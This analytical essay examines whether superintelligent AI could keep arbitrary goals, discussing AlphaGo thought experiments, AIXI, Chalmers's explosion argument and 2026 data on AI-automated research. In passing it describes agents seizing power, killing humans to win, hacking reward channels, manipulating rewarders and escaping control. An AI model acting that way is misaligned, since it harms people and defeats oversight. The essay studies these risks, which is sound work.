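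The argument's weak point is the word "relevant", since a thing has to be relevant to something. The power supply is relevant to winning at chess because the number of wins depends on it. The question of whether chess matters doesn't affect the number of wins, except in odd cases, such as when someone pays the robot to think about it. If relevance means relevance to the agent's goal, that explains why the agent would investigate its power supply but not whether chess matters. Müller and Cannon need a kind of relevance that doesn't depend on the agent's goal, and their examples don't show one.

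### Fourteen thoughts of AlphaGo+++

To show how odd the line would be, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. They list 14 thoughts and claim that, under the risk argument, it could have only the first four. It could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. It could also realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that dominating the world would help it reach its goals, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

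The program is supposed to be unable to have the other ten thoughts. Some are about conduct: winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, the program is responsible for its actions, and keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Others are about harm, including that world domination may involve suffering and that stabbing a person hurts them and so should be avoided. The rest compare goals or outcomes, for example that some things are more important than winning at Go.

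Häggström replies that "accessible" has two meanings. A proposition is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can think about whether it is true. It is strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true. All 14 thoughts must be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can think about them and a superintelligence can think about anything people can. But strong accessibility can fall as intelligence rises. In Häggström's example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs.

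He then argues that some of the ten thoughts are false from the machine's point of view. One is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If the machine cares only about how many games it wins, negative utility means fewer wins. With everything else equal, the number of wins stays the same, so the killing has zero utility and the machine would reject the proposition as false because it is intelligent.

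This answers the charge that the risk argument puts arbitrary limits on what the machine can think. Müller and Cannon's side seemed to mean weak accessibility. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, they wrote that, on their interpretation of the orthogonality thesis, an agent "cannot consider" whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. The thesis includes no such limit. The first list even depends on parts of the second, because a machine would be bad at bribing and dominating people if it didn't know what hurts them or what they value.

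Häggström's argument about strong accessibility is less secure. It works only if "utility" and "better" refer to the machine's own goal, and they don't have to. A machine that understood English would know that people who say promise-keeping is better are not talking about Go. Häggström considers this objection and restates the thought about killing in a form that doesn't depend on anyone's goal, as the claim that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the machine could accept this and still respond "Yes, but so what". It would then have accepted a true statement that many people would treat as a decisive criticism of its plan, without changing its goal.

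The second list therefore mixes several kinds of thought. The table sorts four of them for a machine that cares only about winning at Go:

| Thought | Would the machine accept it? | Would it then change its goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing a person hurts them | Yes, as a fact about people | No |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Yes, because conflicting goals waste effort | No |
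| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal | Not if "better" means more wins; perhaps if it means morally better | Disputed |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Not if "important" means important for its goal; perhaps if it means important in itself | Disputed |

The disputed entries depend partly on whether there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would find and obey.

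### A person who has to win at Go

Steve, the LessWrong commenter who objected to "would be out of human control", tried to show that the two lists could describe a sensible person. In his example, somebody has locked everyone in the world in secret prisons and put you in a lifelike simulation, where all the other people are unconscious computer characters. In one room, you are playing White in a game of Go. If you win, everyone goes free, but if you lose, every human being, including your children, will be tortured forever. You are certain that all of this is true.

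In that position you would bribe your opponent without hesitation. You would want to stay alive, because nobody else will play for White, and you would want as much power as you could get. You would be willing to kill any character who might help Black. You would understand the idea that honest play is more honourable, but you would care about your reputation only because you might need the characters' help. If you considered the idea that some things are more important than winning at Go, you would not see what those things could be.

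The example shows that someone who is neither stupid nor unable to step outside the game can think all 14 thoughts, follow each one through, and still act on roughly the first list. But the example doesn't show that winning at Go could survive reflection as a *final* goal. You want to win because winning saves people, and you would leave the board as soon as you learned that the prisons were empty. The other characters in the story are also unconscious, so the objections about suffering and killing are much weaker. Müller and Cannon could accept the whole story as a case of ethical reflection that happens to recommend winning.

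Steve says he added these details only to help human readers imagine caring about nothing but Go. A machine built to care only about Go wouldn't need false beliefs. It could answer quiz questions about consciousness and suffering correctly without caring about either, much as people don't care about hurting the coloured blocks in the video game Breakout. That may well be right, but the dispute is about whether such an agent could exist, and the thought experiment adds no independent evidence that it could.

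### Whether the line is arbitrary

The critics have a better argument in the expected-utility formula, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. When Omohundro's robot widens its frame, it adds new actions, such as disabling the switch, and new outcomes, such as being unplugged, and it revises its probabilities. To question its goal, it would have to revise the utilities, which are a separate part of the calculation. The robot could keep adding banks, power stations and roboticists to its frame without changing the value it gives to a win. For an agent that works like this, the line between rethinking means and rethinking ends is principled, and Müller and Cannon are wrong to call it arbitrary.

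They have a better case about how a board-game goal could come to cover the wider world. AlphaZero's scoring rule gives a number to each finished game. It doesn't settle whether a win counts if the opponent took a bribe, fell asleep, or was a copy of the program that resigned on the first move. A program that somehow broke out of its board would have to settle such questions, and its old goal wouldn't determine the answers. Whether superior play is more honourable than bribery is close to being one of these questions, since it is partly about what counts as winning at Go. In this case the new outcomes do force the program to partly rethink its goal, and the formula's neat division no longer holds.

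But this gives Müller and Cannon less support than their argument needs. Omohundro's robot avoids the problem if its designers gave it a goal about real games from the start. A program that had to extend its own goal could decide that only fair games count, but it could just as well count whatever the scoreboard records. Neither choice requires any concern for people. A program that has to interpret its goal also doesn't thereby have to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing.

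Müller and Cannon treat the ability to question a goal as if it led naturally to giving the goal up, but the machine would also have to judge the goal worthless and then change what it tries to do. A machine may think about whether winning at Go matters and conclude that it does. Or it may accept that winning at Go is worthless by any human standard and be as unmoved as Häggström's machine is by the total of pleasure and suffering. A machine that wants to win also has some reason to prevent criticism from changing its goal. Skill at moving between frames doesn't determine whether the goal changes. As another LessWrong commenter pointed out, an agent could use that skill like a lawyer, to find the best case for what it already believes.

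Even if reflection would eventually change the machine's goal, it might come too late. Steve imagines a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with supercomputers and proves every possible theorem about Go. It stops to reflect only some 30 million years later, and then realises that Go didn't matter after all. He doesn't believe this would happen, but the story shows that a machine's ability to question its goal offers no protection if it pursues the goal without stopping to question it.

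## AIXI and intelligence as success across all environments

AlphaZero plays board games better than anyone but can do nothing else. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula that gives every possible agent a score. Müller and Cannon count this as instrumental intelligence, because an agent can score high without questioning its goals. But it is far broader than skill at Go, which makes it a good test of their suspicion that an agent able to widen its frame could also come to see that its goals need examining.

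### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A better learner would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

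The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use a reward signal because building a particular goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and telling it the goal in words would require language, which even dogs and cats mostly lack.

The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. Almost all long random strings have high complexity because they have no description much shorter than themselves.

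Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3, and an agent scored 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The weights are 2^(−1) = 1/2 and 2^(−3) = 1/8, so the agent's intelligence is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. If it had scored 0.4 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one, the total would be 0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.3125.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent,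 as the example shows. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity, though Legg and Hutter reply that the difference is small for reasonable choices.

The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it fails in almost every environment except chess. It scores below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. How people would score is unclear, and Legg and Hutter suggest that they might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since the human brain is quite specialised. If so, a machine could surpass people on this measure without being able to overpower them.

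Only behaviour counts towards the score, so a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked well enough. Reflecting on one's goals raises the score only if it leads to more reward.

### The ideal agent

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He and Legg later derived their measure of intelligence from it, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

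AIXI combines two older ideas. The first is a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s. It weights every program that could have produced the observations so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts whatever the weighted programs together make most likely. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this as a universal but incomputable solution to all passive prediction problems, in which the predictor only watches. The second idea is choosing actions by their expected reward, which AIXI needs because its actions affect what happens next.

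As an invented example, suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, one 2 bits long and the other 4. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, going left gives a reward of 0.6 and going right gives 0.4. Under the longer one, left gives 0.1 and right gives 1. If AIXI counts only the next reward, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 for left and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 for right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though left gives the higher reward under the more probable program. If it then receives 0.4, it discards the longer program. The real AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs, and it looks ahead over all its future moves instead of one.

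AIXI is ideal only on a weighted average across environments, and it can fail badly in some of them. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes two worlds in which the agent's first move determines whether it gets a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. The move that earns 1 in one world earns 0 in the other. The agent can't know beforehand which world it is in, so every agent does terribly in one of them.

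Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate its weights. Calculating them requires finding the shortest program that produces something, which means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of these run forever, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are just slow. Hutter shows that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody could be sure that it had settled.

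Hutter's bounded version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps of computing time per turn. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will bring. A program could get its action chosen every time by overestimating the reward, so Hutter admits only programs for which a proof of limited length shows that they never overestimate. On each turn, AIXI-tl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI-tl is at least as intelligent, by a closely related ranking, as any program within the same length and time limits that has such a proof.

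AIXI-tl is computable, but its computing time per turn is proportional to t × 2^l. For programs of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes), 2^l is about 10^301, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The initial search for proofs would usually take even longer.

### From impossible agents to possible ones

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) uses these agents to defend the orthogonality thesis, allowing much the same small exceptions as Bostrom. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals in general situations. He also identifies goals by behaviour, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances counts as having ice cream among its goals.

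Armstrong begins with theoretical agents. Anyone can turn a measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI and its computable relatives work with any such signal. He concludes that in this extreme case the orthogonality thesis "seems true". In an earlier draft of the paper, he treated every goal as a utility function and called the thesis "trivially true".

The published version is right to be more careful, because AIXI maximises the reward signal, not what the signal is supposed to measure. If a camera counts paperclips and sends the count as a reward, AIXI would get more reward by showing the camera a picture of a billion paperclips than by making a million real ones. Hutter notes that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He adds that AIXI might hack into its own reward channel, though he thinks it would probably resist doing so, since hacking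 the channel is unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

So AIXI has one final goal, reward, and many ways of earning it. A theorist could replace reward with some other function of the agent's observations. A goal about paperclips themselves is harder to add, because AIXI models the world with arbitrary programs, and nothing in them is labelled as a paperclip. Armstrong's theoretical agents therefore cover far fewer final goals than he needs.

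His second step moves from theory to the physical world. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with impossibly large resources and some goal G, trying to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would achieve G. If it succeeds, the machine is a physically possible superintelligence with that goal. The agent itself can be impossible, because the argument requires only that the machine could exist.

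According to Armstrong, anyone who denied this would have to claim that no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G. They would also have to claim that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to produce such an algorithm, as would a human society with a million years and every incentive to succeed. That society could not achieve G itself either, however hard it tried. Alien societies would have to do no better, and neither training by reward nor evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with the goal. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims".

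The list is less damaging than it looks. Armstrong himself says that the later claims all derive from the first, so the denier has to defend one bold claim, not seven. Some of the claims also depend on his behavioural test for goals. A society might make paperclips very efficiently because a powerful being had threatened to destroy it if it didn't. By Armstrong's test, paperclips would be that society's goal, even though its members would want them only to survive.

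Armstrong's designer argument also has a gap, because it assumes without proof that the designer can succeed. Anyone who thinks that high intelligence destroys certain goals will reject that assumption, but they then have to explain what would stop the designer. It could predict which line of thought would make its machine give up paperclips, and build a machine that never follows that line or keeps its goal if it does. That machine would be just as dangerous unless the change also made it worse at engineering, strategy or persuasion.

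The formalism also bears on whether intelligence makes an agent kind. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways it might: kindness might benefit the agent, the agent might have lasting kind dispositions, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent AI unless its designers take deliberate steps. Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* that Fox, in a talk, doubted the first route because kindness benefits an agent when others can monitor, punish and reward it, and people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence.

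AIXI would keep its promises to people who controlled its reward until it expected more reward from breaking them. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense therefore doesn't imply kindness, though designers choose the reward and may choose it well.

### The claim that AIXI-tl refutes Müller and Cannon

In the LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter read its central claim as saying that an agent with broad intelligence can't stably have a narrow goal, because reasoning about the goal would destabilise it. He called AIXI-tl a straightforward counterexample because it is unambiguously superintelligent and mathematically simple enough for anyone to see that its goal doesn't change.

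Another participant answered that AIXI can't be an example of a system that reasons about goals without becoming unstable, because it can't reason about goals at all. The side defending the paper agreed. If Müller and Cannon are worried about what reflection does to goals, an agent that never reflects can't show whether reflection makes goals unstable.

This answer is right about how AIXI-tl works. It compares actions by the reward they bring and never compares reward with anything else. But "reason about goals" can mean drawing conclusions about goals or changing one's own goal because of them, and AIXI-tl could do the first. If someone rewarded it for philosophy essays, and its limits were generous enough, it could write an excellent one on whether reward is worth pursuing. It could predict how a saint would answer the question, or how a saint might change a paperclip maker's mind. The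 essay wouldn't change what AIXI-tl did next, except as a way of earning more reward, because its conclusions have no effect on its goal.

The answer also weakens Müller and Cannon's position, because AIXI-tl has as wide a frame as anyone could ask for, yet it never reflects on its goal. If a power cable affects its future reward, for example, some of the programs it runs can take the cable into account. AIXI-tl is therefore a counterexample to the suspicion that a wide frame always brings reflection with it, though not to the claim that reflection changes goals.

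Müller and Cannon still have a good reply, which is that AIXI-tl avoids the frame problem by brute force. It runs every admissible program and acts on the best estimate, so it doesn't have to work out what is relevant. A real machine with limited time would have to select the few considerations that matter and ignore the rest. Müller and Cannon suspect that this skill comes with a tendency to question goals, and an agent that never needs the skill can't be used to test that suspicion. AIXI-tl shows that breadth without reflection is logically possible, but it doesn't show that any machine small enough to exist could have it.

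### A measure of obedience

Taken literally, the formula measures how well an agent obeys its reward signal. A brilliant paperclip maximiser that doesn't care about reward might see exactly how to earn it in the two environments from the earlier example, but ignore it because neither environment contains any wire to make paperclips from. If it picked up 0.1 by accident in each, its score would be 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.0625, far below the 0.5 of the agent that wanted the reward, even though the maximiser might be a much better planner.

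An agent with the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure must choose as AIXI would in every situation it reaches, apart from ties, so it cannot pursue any other goal at the expense of reward. Intelligence and behaviour are therefore not independent at the top of the scale, which makes the measure awkward to use in support of orthogonality.

An agent that scores slightly below the maximum can still behave very differently from AIXI. It could act like AIXI until its observations matched one very complicated history, and then make paperclips forever. If the shortest program that produces that history has 40 bits, the agent would lose on the order of 2^(−40), or one part in a trillion, from its score. Our world may well take far more than 40 bits to describe. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a nearly perfect score about how an agent would behave here, including whether it would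 be competent.

Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent, but they put this system in the environment for simplicity. Moving it into the agent would let the paperclip maximiser score well by making paperclips, but it would also give a perfect score to an agent whose only goal was to do nothing. A better fix is to measure how well the agent's methods of prediction and planning would serve many different goals, whatever its current goal. This is close to what Bostrom meant by intelligence, and AIXI supports his orthogonality thesis in this sense.

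### An agent that cannot improve itself

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't apply to AIXI. The argument requires a machine that is more intelligent than its designers and can design a machine more intelligent than itself. AIXI already has the highest possible score, so it can't design anything more intelligent.

AIXI is also separate from the environment it acts on. Hutter models the two as computers that exchange messages, each with a private memory that the other can't reach. Nothing in the environment can damage AIXI's memory, slow its calculations or rewrite its goal. A real machine runs on physical hardware that its operator can unplug. AIXI can learn that certain actions end its rewards, but it can't represent the fact that its own computation depends on a power supply.

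Hutter is aware of this difficulty for robots. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn that batteries matter. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, as animals do. Omohundro's chess robot avoids the problem because it already knows what happens when somebody unplugs it. AIXI's definition contains no such knowledge. AIXI also can't rewrite its own utility function, so proofs about agents that can do so need a different model.

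AIXI-tl is below the ceiling, because larger values of t and l would make it more capable. But its definition fixes t and l, so nothing it does can change them. At most, it could build a separate, better machine and use it as a tool, if it expected more reward from doing so. That machine could then build another, and something like Good's explosion might begin, while AIXI-tl itself stayed the same and kept seeking reward. Hutter's theorem compares AIXI-tl with other programs of limited size and speed, but an explosion depends on how hard each new machine would be to design, which the theorem doesn't cover.

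## An automated AI researcher and intelligence as the ability to build better AI

AIXI does as well as possible on average across all environments, but it can't improve itself. An automated AI researcher, by contrast, is skilled at designing better machines, the one activity that Good's argument relied on, but may be mediocre at everything else. If intelligence means that skill, an explosion may require much less than the general intelligence that Müller and Cannon have in mind.

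### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's remarks into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. In outline, the argument is:

- There will be AI before long.
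- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
- Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" allows for centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

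The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference between their abilities was fairly small, but Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

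The argument so far treats intelligence as a single quantity, so Chalmers offers another version that doesn't. It starts with any self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with more G. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate. The argument also assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that G loosely tracks some other capacity H, so that large increases in G bring significant increases in H. If both assumptions hold and nothing intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it. H could be planning, persuasion or anything else that people care about, and the argument doesn't depend on which of these capacities counts as intelligence.

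Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation doesn't apply to this version, because the word "intelligence" doesn't occur in it. Their worry about goals now depends on which abilities rise with G. If planning and persuasion rise but the ability to revise final goals doesn't, a machine could go through the whole explosion with its original goal. There is a conflict with the orthogonality thesis only if that ability also rises with G and the machine uses it in a way that rules some goals out.

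How much H rises with G also matters. Suppose each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, and each such rise brings only 1 per cent more H. After 50 generations, G is about 117 times its starting value and H is about 1.6 times. If H is the ability to question final goals, the machine might be far better at research than any human before it became much better than its first ancestor at questioning the purpose of its research.

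### How gains accumulate or fade

Whether G explodes depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation builds a successor that is 10 per cent better, capability doubles about every 7.3 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.1). If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), capability levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level, the limit of the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …. There is no explosion in this second case, even though every machine designs a better one, as Good expected.

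Other patterns lie in between. In the middle row of this table, the gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation:

| Gain per generation | Capability after 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.59 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but about 620 generations to double |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never passes about 1.21 |

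Diminishing returns therefore don't have to produce a ceiling, but progress without a ceiling can still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

Generations may also get shorter. Suppose gains stay at 10 per cent, the first generation takes a year, and a machine with twice the capability works twice as fast. The second generation then takes 1/1.1 years, the third takes 1/1.21, and infinitely many generations take 11 years in total. No physical machine can become infinitely capable, so at least one of these assumptions would have to fail before the 11 years are up. The growth model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes how much a more capable AI speeds up research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research.

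Economists have worked out a condition for growth of this kind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms changes the speed of further improvement by s per cent directly, because earlier ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also makes AI c per cent more capable, and each extra per cent of capability speeds up improvement by r per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if:

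s + r × c > 1

Suppose, with invented values, that s is 0.5, r is 0.2 and c is 2. The total is then 0.9, and the growth rate gradually falls. If r rises to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines could take over AI research completely and still not meet the condition for accelerating growth.

Progress could also speed up a good deal before machines take over AI research completely. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticises a risk report by the AI company Anthropic for missing this possibility.

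### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of an explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, one slow step can hold back a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have also brought much smaller increases in what machines can do.

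Historical evidence supports his view about ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct effect s has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort.

They also show how much a bottleneck can limit progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 1 + 1 = 2 units to 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so a hundredfold improvement in one process reduces the total computing power needed by only about half. Progress would speed up briefly and then stall until AI improved the other process as well.

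Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is weak evidence against this. It covers a narrow range of human ability at a time when nobody had yet found the basic ideas of computing. The proportionality thesis has to hold for many generations of machines searching for much harder ideas.

Bostrom's argument is different and relies on what he calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent. If a constant effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months, each further unit of intelligence must be getting easier to add, so recalcitrance is falling. Once the system does the work itself, the effort would grow too, and the two effects together would produce an explosion. Thorstad replies, according to a *Summary* of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the 18-month figure comes mainly from hardware, but 50 years of better hardware have brought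 diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

A common reply to Thorstad is that AI would increase the amount of research even as the problems get harder. If ideas become twice as hard to find but AI supplies four times as much effort, progress is still twice as fast. His historical evidence comes from industries in which better products did not turn into more researchers. In the condition above, s can be well below 1 and the total can still exceed 1 if r × c is large enough. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but Thorstad treats them as only one of several reasons for doubt. Anyone making this reply also has to give an actual value for r × c.

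Defenders can also make a weaker claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the hypothesis as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That could happen without any machine becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The risk argument may not need such a machine either, since a modest advantage in the right abilities might be enough for an AI to escape control. Thorstad could therefore be right about the hypothesis he attacks even if this weaker one is true.

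### How much AI research machines did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of how much their own models contribute to research. All of these figures are self-reported.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew these figures from internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the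 company concedes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries its own risk.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

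OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) covers March to October, when the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them.

An intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI itself is improving, which none of this measures. METR tried to measure it in an 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports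 that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the earlier pace was 1, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

METR stressed that its estimates were very uncertain. METR is separate from Anthropic, but as Salvaggio notes, Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if the figure is right, a constant 1.9-fold speedup is not an intelligence explosion.

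Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their rough figures, 1 per cent more research effort improves algorithms by about 1 per cent, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop keeps going only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by at least another 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

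The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the return per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

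The conclusion depends heavily on these surveys. TRT Haber mentions informal ones at Anthropic in which staff claimed gains of up to twelvefold. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. But newer models score higher on the index, which would lower the figure, and METR warned that the surveys were not firm evidence.

AI agents have done less well in independent tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. The agents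 did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed more in judgment than in technique. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. An agent running on a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

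Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading a machine's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem, but the scores were low enough that a modest bias would hardly change the verdict. A more serious limitation is that companies released several stronger models later in the year.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark from December that tests some of those models on 45 tasks in AI research and development, which about 60 researchers contributed for Scale Labs. Each task has a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's result is the share of the gap between them that it closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11 per cent of a set of problems and the agent solves 74 per cent, the agent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71 per cent. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7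 per cent of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A perfect score may be impossible, so 29.7 per cent doesn't mean that the model is 29.7 per cent of the way to replacing a researcher. But the difference between kinds of task suggests that AI research takes several skills, which are improving at different speeds.

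Wen (2026) reaches a similar view in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field. Existing systems can retain useful changes they make to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. No study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Whether a better researcher would question its goal

Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest at what Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence. They rarely reconsidered a failing approach, and they were poor judges of whether they had solved the problem. A machine that replaced human researchers altogether would have to be good at both. So it seems that G must include the ability to change one's view of what the problem is.

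But a researcher who drops a failing hypothesis gives up only an instrumental goal, like a general who abandons a battle to win the war. Even choosing a whole research programme can be a choice of means, if the aim is to raise capability as much as possible. The researcher never has to ask whether more capable AI is worth having, and many human researchers have had successful careers without settling that question.

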